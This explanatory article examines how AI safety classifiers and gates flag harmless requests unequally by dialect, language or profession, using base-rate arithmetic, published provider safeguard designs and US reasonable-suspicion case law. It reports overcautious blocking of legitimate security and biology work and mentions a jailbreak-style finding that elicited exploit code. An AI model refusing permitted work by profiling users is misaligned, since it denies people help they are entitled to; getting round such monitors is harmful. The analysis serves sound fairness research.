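# Disparate suspicion when AI systems infer malicious intent from how users write

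## What it means for an AI system to suspect a user

Disparate suspicion occurs when an automated safety check treats harmless requests from some groups of users as suspect more often, or on less evidence, than those from other groups. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these checks because some people try to use the models for fraud, hacking or weapons. Intent inference means estimating, from a user's words and their context, how likely the user is to intend harm. A gate is the automated check that decides whether the model answers normally, gives a restricted answer or refuses, and a flag is a gate's decision to treat a request or an account as suspect. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs gates on every request to its Fable models and calls them "intentionally broad" in a help page, *Why Claude switched models in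 your conversation with Fable models*.

Here is one request in three invented versions. In standard English, it is "My brother forgot the password to his old laptop and asked me to get his photos off it. How can I get in?" In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, it might be "My brother done forgot the password to his old laptop and he been asking me to get his pictures off it. How I'm supposed to get in?" Someone who learned English as an adult might write, "My brother forgot password of his old laptop and he ask me to take his photos from it. How I can enter?"

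The task, the reason and the owner's permission are the same in all three. The grammar indicates where the writer learned to speak and gives no evidence of what the writer will do with the laptop. It could still change a gate's estimate. If the malicious examples in the gate's training data happened to contain more of one variety, the gate would learn that correlation. Even if people who write in one variety really did send more malicious requests, making grammar a weak predictor of intent, a gate that used it would be judging individuals by their group.

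*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports a jump of this kind in NSFW-T, an open-source filter for image generators. NSFW-T scored a harmless request for a photograph of an unmade bed and a laptop at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE, so the change in dialect alone moved the request past the 0.5 cut-off for "toxic". NSFW-T is a small classifier, much simpler than the safeguards around the leading chatbots, so the numbers there would probably differ.

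### Harmful requests and harmful intent

A request is harmful if a full answer would help someone do damage, regardless of who asks. Harmful intent means that the person asking wants to do damage, and such a person can still make a harmless request, as when a poisoner asks only when the pharmacy closes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. Questions about that work look dangerous but have an innocent purpose.

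The words of a message often don't show whether the sender means harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", first from an unknown adult and then from an older sibling who is planning a surprise present. They are writing about moderating messages between people, where a system can at least look up who the sender is, whereas a filter on a chatbot usually has less information.

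Gates therefore rely on phrasing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's o3 model two prompts that sought the same figures for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt written in dry technical language but refused the one that opened with a plain "tell me how". An engineer would tend to write the first prompt and a hobbyist the second, so a gate could favour people with a particular profession or education without any information about either. Yuan and colleagues also concede that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their intent classifier errs on the side of caution, labelling some arguably ambiguous prompts as malicious.

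Their remedy was to train GPT-5 on the safety of its output, meaning whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. This makes the model less dependent on guesses about the user, though intent still counts. A user who says they want to blow up a building gets a refusal even for general information that the policy otherwise allows. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) takes the opposite approach and instructs a classifier to state what the user literally asks for, then look for a hidden harmful purpose. This choice matters for disparity because assessing the person behind a request gives a system a basis for weighing how that person writes. A system that assesses only the request has no basis for treating the three laptop questions differently, provided it can parse them.

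### Confusion and suspicion

A model may also fail to answer because it could not understand the request. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) classifies refusals of instructions with faulty syntax as "cannot" and refusals of illegal instructions as "should not". In its published specification of model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) lists mistakes about a user's goals separately from harmful instructions, and recommends clarifying questions for such mistakes. Better language training would also reduce confusion, but it would not help a user whose request the system interpreted correctly and still flagged.

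It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it suspects the user or is confused by the request. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete fragments of Wikipedia sentences, and varied the dialect of the instruction and the race that the user stated. Of the 1,743 failures to complete the task, only 38 were explicit refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías count the evasions as refusals, since the user doesn't get a completion in either case, and attribute them to safety training that reacts to stated identity. The counts alone don't establish that cause, because a model that receives half a sentence and asks for the rest may just be confused. But for 706 fragments, the outcome changed with how the user's identity was conveyed. The fragment itself stayed the same, so its being unclear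 cannot explain the change.

A model can also appear cautious because it handles a language poorly. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that they often failed to assist with unsafe requests because their replies were linguistically inadequate, not because they refused. Treating every unhelpful reply as a sign of good judgement would therefore overrate these models.

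Two kinds of experiment can distinguish between the causes. Kim and colleagues added random typos to standard English prompts until the text was as far from the original, on a numerical measure of similarity, as the dialect version was. The typos and the dialect did not raise the flag rate equally, so unfamiliar spelling was not the only cause. The filters reacted to the dialect features in particular. The other kind of experiment examines the model's internals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share an internal core and then diverge by type. That method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

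### Why most flags are wrong when malice is rare

The base rate is the share of all requests, or of one group's requests, that are malicious. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the gate flags. The hit rate, or precision, is the share of flags that are correct. The threshold is the level of estimated risk above which the gate flags a request.

It is easy to mistake a low false positive rate for a high hit rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a gate catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It makes 99 correct flags. It also makes 9,999 false ones, because 1% of 999,900 harmless requests is a large number. The hit rate is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%. In general, with base rate π, detection rate s and false positive rate q:

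hit rate = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) uses this identity to show that flags are right at least half the time only if s/q is at least (1 − π)/π. The invented gate has a ratio of 99 but would need 9,999 to meet that standard, which means a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Pollanen studies the tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial. At a base rate of 3%, those tools would need a ratio of about 32, and published evidence puts their ratios between 2 and 6. The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no classifier.

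*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in programs that watch for attackers taking control of an AI agent. One detector that ranked cases well overall still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of a harder set of harmless cases. The false positive rate therefore depends on whose harmless activity is sampled, and people whose legitimate work resembles an attack can expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

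A good gate can have a low hit rate. Raising the threshold spares harmless users but lets more malicious requests through, so a provider may accept a great many false flags where the possible harm is a biological weapon. Anthropic openly does this with its "safety margin", a band of biology requests that its classifiers block on purpose even though they are very probably harmless. This leaves open the question of who sends the requests in that band.

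Suppose two groups each send 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and the gate's false positive rate is 1% for group A and 2% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 2% |
| Correct flags | 99 | 99 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Hit rate | 0.98% | 0.49% |

Group B behaves exactly as group A does but receives two-thirds of the false flags. If B sent only a tenth of all requests, it would still receive 18% of the false flags. B's error rate per request is double A's, and the gap widens when consequences depend on repeated flags. If a provider reviewed any account with three or more flags in 100 requests, and false flags occurred at random, about 8% of harmless users in group A would face a review, compared with 32% in group B.

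*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) defines two terms from discrimination law. Disparate treatment occurs when a person's group membership changes the decision, and disparate impact occurs when the outcomes fall disproportionately on one group. An AI system that applied a different threshold of suspicion to each nationality would be engaging in disparate treatment. A system that has no information about nationality but flags second-language grammar more often would have a disparate impact. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains that under American law, a disparate impact is unlawful only if the practice lacks a legitimate business purpose or has a less discriminatory alternative. That doctrine covers regulated decisions such as hiring and housing, so applying it to chatbots is an analogy.

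### Three explanations for unequal flag rates

Suppose a provider finds that its gate flags one group twice as often as another. The groups may behave differently, the score may be less accurate for one group, or one group may face a lower threshold for being flagged.

Even a sound score can produce unequal error rates when groups differ in conduct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) constructs an example in which a given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups. With a single threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate is 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other, solely because the base rates differ (roughly 50% and 30%, inferred from the other figures). Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 equalizes the false positive rates but holds that group to a stricter standard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that gaps in error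 rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions.

Those base rates are far higher than is plausible for a chatbot, which weakens the explanation considerably. Suppose one group sent malicious requests ten times as often as another, at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The earlier gate, which catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, would flag 1.10% of the first group's requests and 1.01% of the second's. Doubling the flag rate would require malicious requests to be about a hundred times as common. Where malice is rare, the conduct that affects flag rates is mostly innocent, such as security staff asking about exploits or virologists asking about viruses.

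A less accurate score can burden a group even if its members behave no differently from anyone else. Pollanen proves this for tools that count risk markers. If a marker is more common among the harmless members of one group, the tool flags more of them, and its best achievable hit rate for that group is lower, even when base rates are equal. In policing, the markers include past arrests, which heavy patrols increase. For a gate, the marker could be a phrase that is ordinary in one dialect. Kim and colleagues found that NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English.

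Inaccuracy can also mean fewer flags. In the same experiments, the share of toxic prompts that OpenAI's moderation service caught was 3.1 percentage points lower in AAE than in standard English. A system that recognises nothing in a language flags nobody who writes in it, so it produces no false positives in that language. Sabadin and colleagues, who tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, warn that reporting only false positives can make the language a system handles worst look the most fairly treated.

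If the gate has a lower threshold for one group, it acts against that group on less evidence. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, treat this as discrimination by definition when police officers do it in deciding whom to search. A provider could do it by setting separate thresholds for countries or languages. A single threshold can have the same effect if the scores are inflated for one group. If everyone in a group scores 0.2 too high, a common threshold of 0.5 works as a threshold of 0.3 for them. An auditor who sees only which users were flagged cannot tell inflated scores from a lowered threshold, and needs to compare the scores with what the users were actually doing.

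Research on policing and lending offers two kinds of tests for choosing between these explanations. Benchmark tests compare the rate at which a group is flagged with the rate expected without bias. Outcome tests, which *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces to the economist Gary Becker, compare groups' hit rates, meaning the share of flags that prove correct. A lower hit rate in one group suggests that its members were flagged on weaker evidence.

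## How a message becomes a flag, a weaker model or a suspended account

Both tests start from a count of flags, and a current system can flag a user in three places. The model that writes the answer may refuse. A separate classifier, usually a smaller AI system that only sorts requests and replies, may stop the exchange regardless of what the model would have done. The provider may also restrict an account because of messages sent from it over days or weeks. An auditor needs to know which of the three happened, because retraining the model won't help a user whom the classifier stopped.

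Users can often tell these responses apart. When the model itself refuses, the user sees an ordinary reply. When a classifier stops a request in Claude's apps, the user sees a notice and an answer labeled with the name of the weaker model that wrote it. A business that loses access to OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, receives an error code.

Providers keep these layers separate on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. But this separation also means that more harmless requests are stopped. Suppose two layers make errors independently, and each misses 10% of malicious requests and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Only 1% of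 malicious requests get past both, but together the layers stop 1.99% of harmless requests, almost twice as many as either would alone.

### What the gate reads and how it sorts

The user might send the question about the brother's laptop, "How can I get in?", to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. These safeguards therefore account for much of the difference between what the public gets and what a vetted laboratory gets.

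Fable's classifiers review everything the model reads, which Anthropic says includes stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. If a search for help with the laptop returned a page on cracking passwords, the classifiers would read that page too. They also review earlier messages, so a user who switches back to Fable after a block may be blocked again because the original request is still in the conversation. Two people who type the same question can therefore be treated differently for reasons that comparing their messages would not reveal.

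Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a cybersecurity gate with two stages. A probe, which reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained as a classifier then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this classifier on harmful exchanges, some of them altered to resemble jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself. Anthropic describes the data by type of attack, but the mix of dialects and languages would matter as much for disparity.

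OpenAI's gate for GPT-6 Astra works similarly. Fast topical classifiers check every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content. They send any they find to a "safety reasoner", a model that compares the reply with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks replies in the high-risk categories. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor Astra's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern associated with harmful content, the reply pauses on the user's screen until a second check clears or blocks it. OpenAI later published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers newer models, in November, so some details may have changed.

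Screening by topic first spares most users closer examination. Mistakes in the second stage affect people who write about the covered subjects and people whose wording happens to resemble writing about those subjects.

### The written rules

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it trains Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

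| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks), exploit development, bypassing authentication | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
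| Benign use | Debugging, patching, incident response, IT administration | Allow |

The laptop question could fall under two of these headings. Helping someone get back into their own computer is ordinary IT administration, but getting past a login also bypasses authentication. "How do I reset a forgotten password?" suggests IT administration, while "How can I get in?" could more easily be read as bypassing authentication. Although the rules cover activities and don't mention style, style can still affect which activity the classifier detects.

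Anthropic calls the rules for its biology classifier a "constitution". It reports that when it revised them in the summer of 2026, its staff wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. The classifier therefore learns the rules largely from examples. It may depart from them on phrasing that the examples lacked, and nobody could predict where by reading the rules.

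### What a flag costs the user

If the classifier blocks the laptop question, Claude reruns it on a less capable fallback model. Cybersecurity requests currently go to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced AI go to Opus 5. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may block the request again. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up, and Anthropic offers no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

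The weaker model's answer would probably do just as well for the laptop, but security professionals lose more. The classifiers fired so consistently during Anthropic's tests of cyber capability that Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any reply, including those its biology classifier stops, to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point.

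### Why a low threshold catches so many harmless requests

A provider can derive its threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_fp the cost of flagging a harmless request and C_fn the cost of missing a harmful one. On average, flagging the request costs (1 − p) × C_fp and letting it through costs p × C_fn. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

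p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging is a 50% chance of harm. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the rule flags a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. A ratio of 999 is not excessive where a miss might contribute to a biological weapon.

Fallback to a weaker model lowers the threshold for flagging, because a weaker answer harms the user less than a refusal does. If it does a tenth of the harm, the threshold drops from 0.1% to about 0.01%. A milder penalty therefore justifies flagging more people. That reasoning is sound for users who barely notice the weaker model, but a virologist who needs the stronger one is harmed nearly as much as she would be by a refusal. A provider that averages the harm over all its users will set the threshold too low for her.

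A low threshold also makes the gate sensitive to small errors in the score. Suppose that of 1,000,000 harmless requests, 5,000 score above 0.1%, another 15,000 score between 0.05% and 0.1%, and the rest score lower. If the same requests were written in a dialect for which the classifier doubles every score, false flags would rise from 5,000 to 20,000, although none of the additional requests would gain more than a tenth of a percentage point. With a threshold of 50%, the doubling would matter only for requests that already scored above 25%, and few harmless requests would. The jump in Kim and colleagues' example of the unmade bed was much larger, at almost tenfold.

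The formula also assumes that one in a thousand requests with a score of 0.1% is harmful. Only about ten of every 10,000 such requests should then be harmful, so to check whether the score means the same thing in every dialect or language, an auditor would have to determine which of tens of thousands of requests in each were harmful.

### Anthropic's safety margin

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic uses the same logic, without a formula, to explain its choice of boundary. Its safety margin covers cybersecurity as well as biology, so a security request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier underrates. It also limits the harm from jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the boundary may unlock only tasks within the margin, which were probably harmless anyway.

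Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, than for any earlier model. The underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the company wanted the public to have its other abilities straight away. In biology it went further and blocked almost every query at launch. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Most users benefited from the decision, but it led to false flags for people who work in security and biology.

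A second tightening came the same month. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, regardless of their conduct. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

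Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Ordinary programmers faced more suspicion because of something other people had discovered, even though their own behaviour had not changed.

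Anthropic has since narrowed the biology margin, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. For cybersecurity, it kept a wide margin on Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater capability, though it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. OpenAI accepts a similar tradeoff. Before releasing Astra, it warned that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In biology tests by SecureBio, an outside tester, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

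The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Fable's rules cover penetration testing, so blocking a request from a penetration tester who has her client's written permission counts as correct under this definition, even though she intends no harm. A provider could therefore report zero false positives and still block every harmless request she makes.

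### From flagged requests to suspended accounts

OpenAI also acts on patterns of use. According to its developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, the company monitors API traffic to models with high cyber capability for signs of suspicious activity, and may temporarily revoke access if the traffic passes certain thresholds. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less history to review. OpenAI expects these checks to affect only a small portion of traffic and acknowledges that they may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

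A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach a code called a "safety identifier" to each request to distinguish one end user from another. OpenAI can then suspend the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, and the wording leaves it unclear whether review and warnings come first in that case too.

Pooling users in this way can make an innocent organisation look suspicious. Suppose a company has 500 harmless users who each send 20 requests a day, and the gate wrongly flags 0.1% of those requests. Each user gets a false flag about once every 50 days, but the company gets about ten a day. If the limit were five flags a day and errors occurred at random, the company would reach it on about 97% of days. OpenAI could avoid this by setting the limit as a share of traffic, and may well do so. But this limit would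 still disadvantage a service whose users write in a way the gate wrongly flags more often, such as a tutoring app for people learning English. If the gate flagged their requests twice as often, the app would be more likely to reach the limit, and all of its users could lose access, including those who had never been flagged.

Individual accounts face a wider range of penalties. When an account reaches a risk threshold for biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may send it to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor the account more closely, restrict certain capabilities, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

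OpenAI also switches Astra to a stricter setting for accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Under this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally answer. If these refusals counted as new evidence against the account, a few early false flags would make later ones more likely, and a small initial difference between groups would grow. OpenAI says that it uses "a variety of signals" but does not specify whether these refusals are among them.

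### Intent or subject matter?

These gates mostly screen individual requests by subject matter. The first stage at both companies filters by topic. In the second, Anthropic's rules sort activities by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that work in the high-risk category can be legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It still expects to block the whole category because it cannot yet limit access to people it trusts.

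Some of the rules use an activity as a stand-in for intent. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but the gate blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't, but concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. A hobbyist trying to secure a device whose manufacturer has gone out of business would have such a reason. The rule profiles her by her technique, treating her as a likely attacker because of what most people who use that technique are assumed to want.

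OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for approved security defenders, show how little an ordinary user's purpose counts. Defenders write proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. When only the user's approved status changed, Astra's completion rate on tasks that involved writing these exploits rose from 2.4% under standard access to 92% with Daybreak Blue.

An early user report is also consistent with a gate that reacts to topics. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's published rules list incident response as benign, so the gate was either making errors or applying its safety margin. The report covers one person's initial testing in June 2026, and Anthropic has since reduced blocks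 on defensive work.

Intent has a larger role in the model's own responses. OpenAI tests whether Astra can recognise a harmful purpose from a whole conversation about violence or self-harm when, typically, no single message reveals it. An additional safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, so what people say about themselves can change the outcome.

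Account review relies most explicitly on inferred intent. OpenAI may penalise dual-use activity that its rules would otherwise tolerate if it sees "signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". Classifiers on individual requests are most likely to burden people because of their profession, and dialect matters when it causes a classifier to mistake one subject for another. Judging an account's intent leaves more room for how the user writes to count as evidence, and the user can lose the account as a result.

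## The reasonable-suspicion standard in policing and what carries over

Police officers also infer intent from ambiguous behaviour, and American courts have developed rules on how much evidence an officer needs before acting on such an inference. The central case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, saw two men take turns walking past a shop, looking in the window and returning to confer. They made about a dozen trips in all. Suspecting a robbery, McFadden stopped them and a third man who had joined them, patted down their outer clothing and found guns on two of the three.

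McFadden did not have probable cause, the stronger evidence that an arrest requires. The Court upheld his actions under a lower standard, now called reasonable suspicion. An officer may briefly stop someone if specific, articulable facts about that person, together with rational inferences from them, suggest a crime, but a hunch is not enough. The reasons for the stop must also justify what the officer does next. McFadden could feel for weapons because he had grounds to fear an armed robbery, but those grounds would not have justified reading the men's letters.

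The Supreme Court has never defined reasonable suspicion as a specific probability. When the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges for a 1982 article, they put it at about 30% on average. The hypothetical gate's 1% hit rate is far below that, though a blocked request is usually a much smaller burden than a frisk.

### How courts treat ambiguous cues

*United States v. Sokolow* (1989) concerned a profile of drug couriers. Andrew Sokolow had paid $2,100 for airline tickets from a roll of $20 bills, travelled under an alias and flown from Honolulu to Miami for 48 hours in July. Drug agents stopped him on his return and found cocaine in his luggage. An appeals court ruled the stop unlawful. By the U.S. Supreme Court's account, the appeals court wanted evidence of ongoing crime and "[e]mpirical documentation" that the agents' combination of facts did not describe many innocent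 people. The second requirement is close to asking for the profile's false positive rate.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test by seven votes to two. It held that facts consistent with innocent travel can add up to reasonable suspicion, and that their presence in a "drug courier profile" doesn't change their value as evidence. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that such profiles could fit almost anyone, since agents had in different cases found it suspicious to leave a plane first, last and in the middle. The majority's leniency is harder to justify for an AI provider. Airport agents had no practical way to count the innocent travellers who matched their profile, but a provider can measure how often its classifier flags harmless requests by running it on a sample it has checked.

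In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a man ran away when he saw a convoy of police cars in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. Five justices held that the location alone would not have justified a stop but that unprovoked flight there did. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the other four, wrote that innocent people also run from the police, particularly members of minorities who believe that contact with officers is dangerous. If so, flight is weaker evidence against them than against others. Something similar could happen with a gate, because a harmless user whom it has wrongly blocked will often reword the request, and repeated rewording can look like an attempt to get around the safeguards.

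*United States v. Arvizu* (2002) dealt with combining cues. A Border Patrol agent in Arizona had stopped a minivan on a back road used by smugglers. The driver had slowed down and stiffened, and the children in the back had waved mechanically. An appeals court examined ten such facts one at a time and gave seven of them little or no weight. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because officers may weigh the facts together.

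Weighing cues together works only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that 10% of a population is guilty of something and that each of three cues is three times as common among the guilty as among the innocent. If the cues are independent, someone who shows all three has a 75% chance of being guilty. If the cues always occur together, the second and third add nothing and the chance is only 25%. Three features of one dialect nearly always occur together, so a classifier that treats them as separate warnings will overestimate the chance that the dialect's speakers are malicious.

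### What 4.4 million stops produced

Terry, Sokolow, Wardlow and Arvizu were all carrying something illegal. Courts mostly review stops when a defendant wants to exclude what the officer found, so they rarely hear about stops where officers found nothing. But in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), the plaintiffs challenged the police department's whole practice of stopping people. New York officers made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and 88% ended without an arrest or a summons. Officers frisked people in about half of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks.

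| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of city residents (2010) | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Share of stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Stops that produced a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops that produced other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Judge Shira Scheindlin found the city liable both for stops without reasonable suspicion and for racial discrimination. She appointed a monitor, and the city dropped its appeal in 2014. The two sides had disagreed about what share of stops to expect for each group, which is the problem benchmark tests address.

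The officers' stated reasons were also poor. They recorded each stop on a form with boxes for common grounds such as "furtive movements", which one officer said could include changing direction or walking in a certain way. The share of forms with no specific suspected crime listed rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. Requiring officers to give reasons did little good when almost any behaviour fitted one of the boxes and supervisors seldom questioned the answers.

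### Ethnicity and language as grounds for suspicion

In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), Border Patrol officers stopped a car in southern California only because its occupants looked Mexican. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to justify the stop, but it allowed Mexican appearance to count as one relevant factor near the border. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices were especially swayed by a government claim that between 1 and 12 million unauthorised migrants lived in the country and 85% of them were Mexican.

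The 85% figure is the share of unauthorised migrants who were Mexican. An officer looking at a driver needs to know the share of people of Mexican appearance who are unauthorised, which could be far lower. A provider could make the same mistake with language. Even if most of the fraud attempts it caught were in one language, nearly everyone writing in that language could be harmless.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025) partly concerned the use of language as a basis for suspicion. In July 2025, during immigration raids in and around Los Angeles, a federal judge temporarily barred agents from stopping people based solely on four factors, alone or combined: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and type of work. The Supreme Court suspended her order on September 8, and the majority gave no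 reasons.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, explaining his own vote, wrote that the plaintiffs probably could not seek such a broad order because they could not show that agents were likely to stop them again. He also thought the factors, taken together, could amount to reasonable suspicion. He estimated that about 10% of the region's people were there illegally, and noted that many of them came from Mexico or Central America, spoke little English and did certain kinds of work. He wrote that ethnicity alone could not justify a stop but could be relevant alongside other factors. He described the stops as brief and said that people who were there lawfully could promptly go free.

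Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, replied by quoting a 1980 decision that the factors described "a very large category of presumably innocent" people. More than 37% of Los Angeles County's residents speak Spanish at home. She also disputed that the stops were brief. Agents pushed one plaintiff against a fence with his arms twisted behind his back and took another to a warehouse for questioning, although both had told agents they were citizens.

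Her figure and Kavanaugh's show that speaking Spanish is weak evidence of being in the county illegally. If 10% of the county's residents were there illegally and all of those people spoke Spanish at home, about 73% of Spanish speakers would still be there lawfully, and speaking Spanish would be 3.3 times as common among people there illegally as among everyone else. The other three factors add less than they seem to, because ethnicity, language, workplace and type of work overlap heavily in Los Angeles. A cue as strong as language would be even less useful to a gate. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, the cue would raise the estimated chance that a request was malicious to only about one in 3,000.

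In another case that December, Kavanaugh wrote that officers "must not make interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity". In February 2026, the Los Angeles judge let most of the lawsuit continue and called the government's account of the Supreme Court's decision "false", according to Mealey's *Government’s Portrayal Of High Court Ruling In LA Patrols Case Is ‘False’* (2026).

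On October 23, 2026, after reviewing new evidence, she issued another injunction. She found in her *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the plaintiffs would probably prove a policy of stopping people just because they looked Latino, or Latino and working class. The finding is preliminary, and the government has appealed, as Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*.

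The 2025 order named language and accent, but the policy described in the 2026 order is defined by appearance and class. The Supreme Court's majority gave no reasons and Kavanaugh's opinion does not bind lower courts, so the case has not settled how much weight an officer may give to the way someone speaks.

### The argument over statistical profiling

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended much of statistical profiling in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that evidence that seems specific to one person also depends on generalisations. McFadden's inference, for example, depended on a belief about what men who repeatedly look into a shop window usually intend. A written profile based on data may also be more accurate than an officer's private assumptions, and easier to criticise.

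Schauer argued that society may have good reason to ignore even an accurate racial generalisation in policing, because people tend to give race more weight than the data support and because using it adds to the harm of past discrimination. Society can instead spread the burden, for instance by having all passengers wait longer at an airport. His argument shows that objecting to generalisation as such would rule out every classifier, but not that dialect is an acceptable input.

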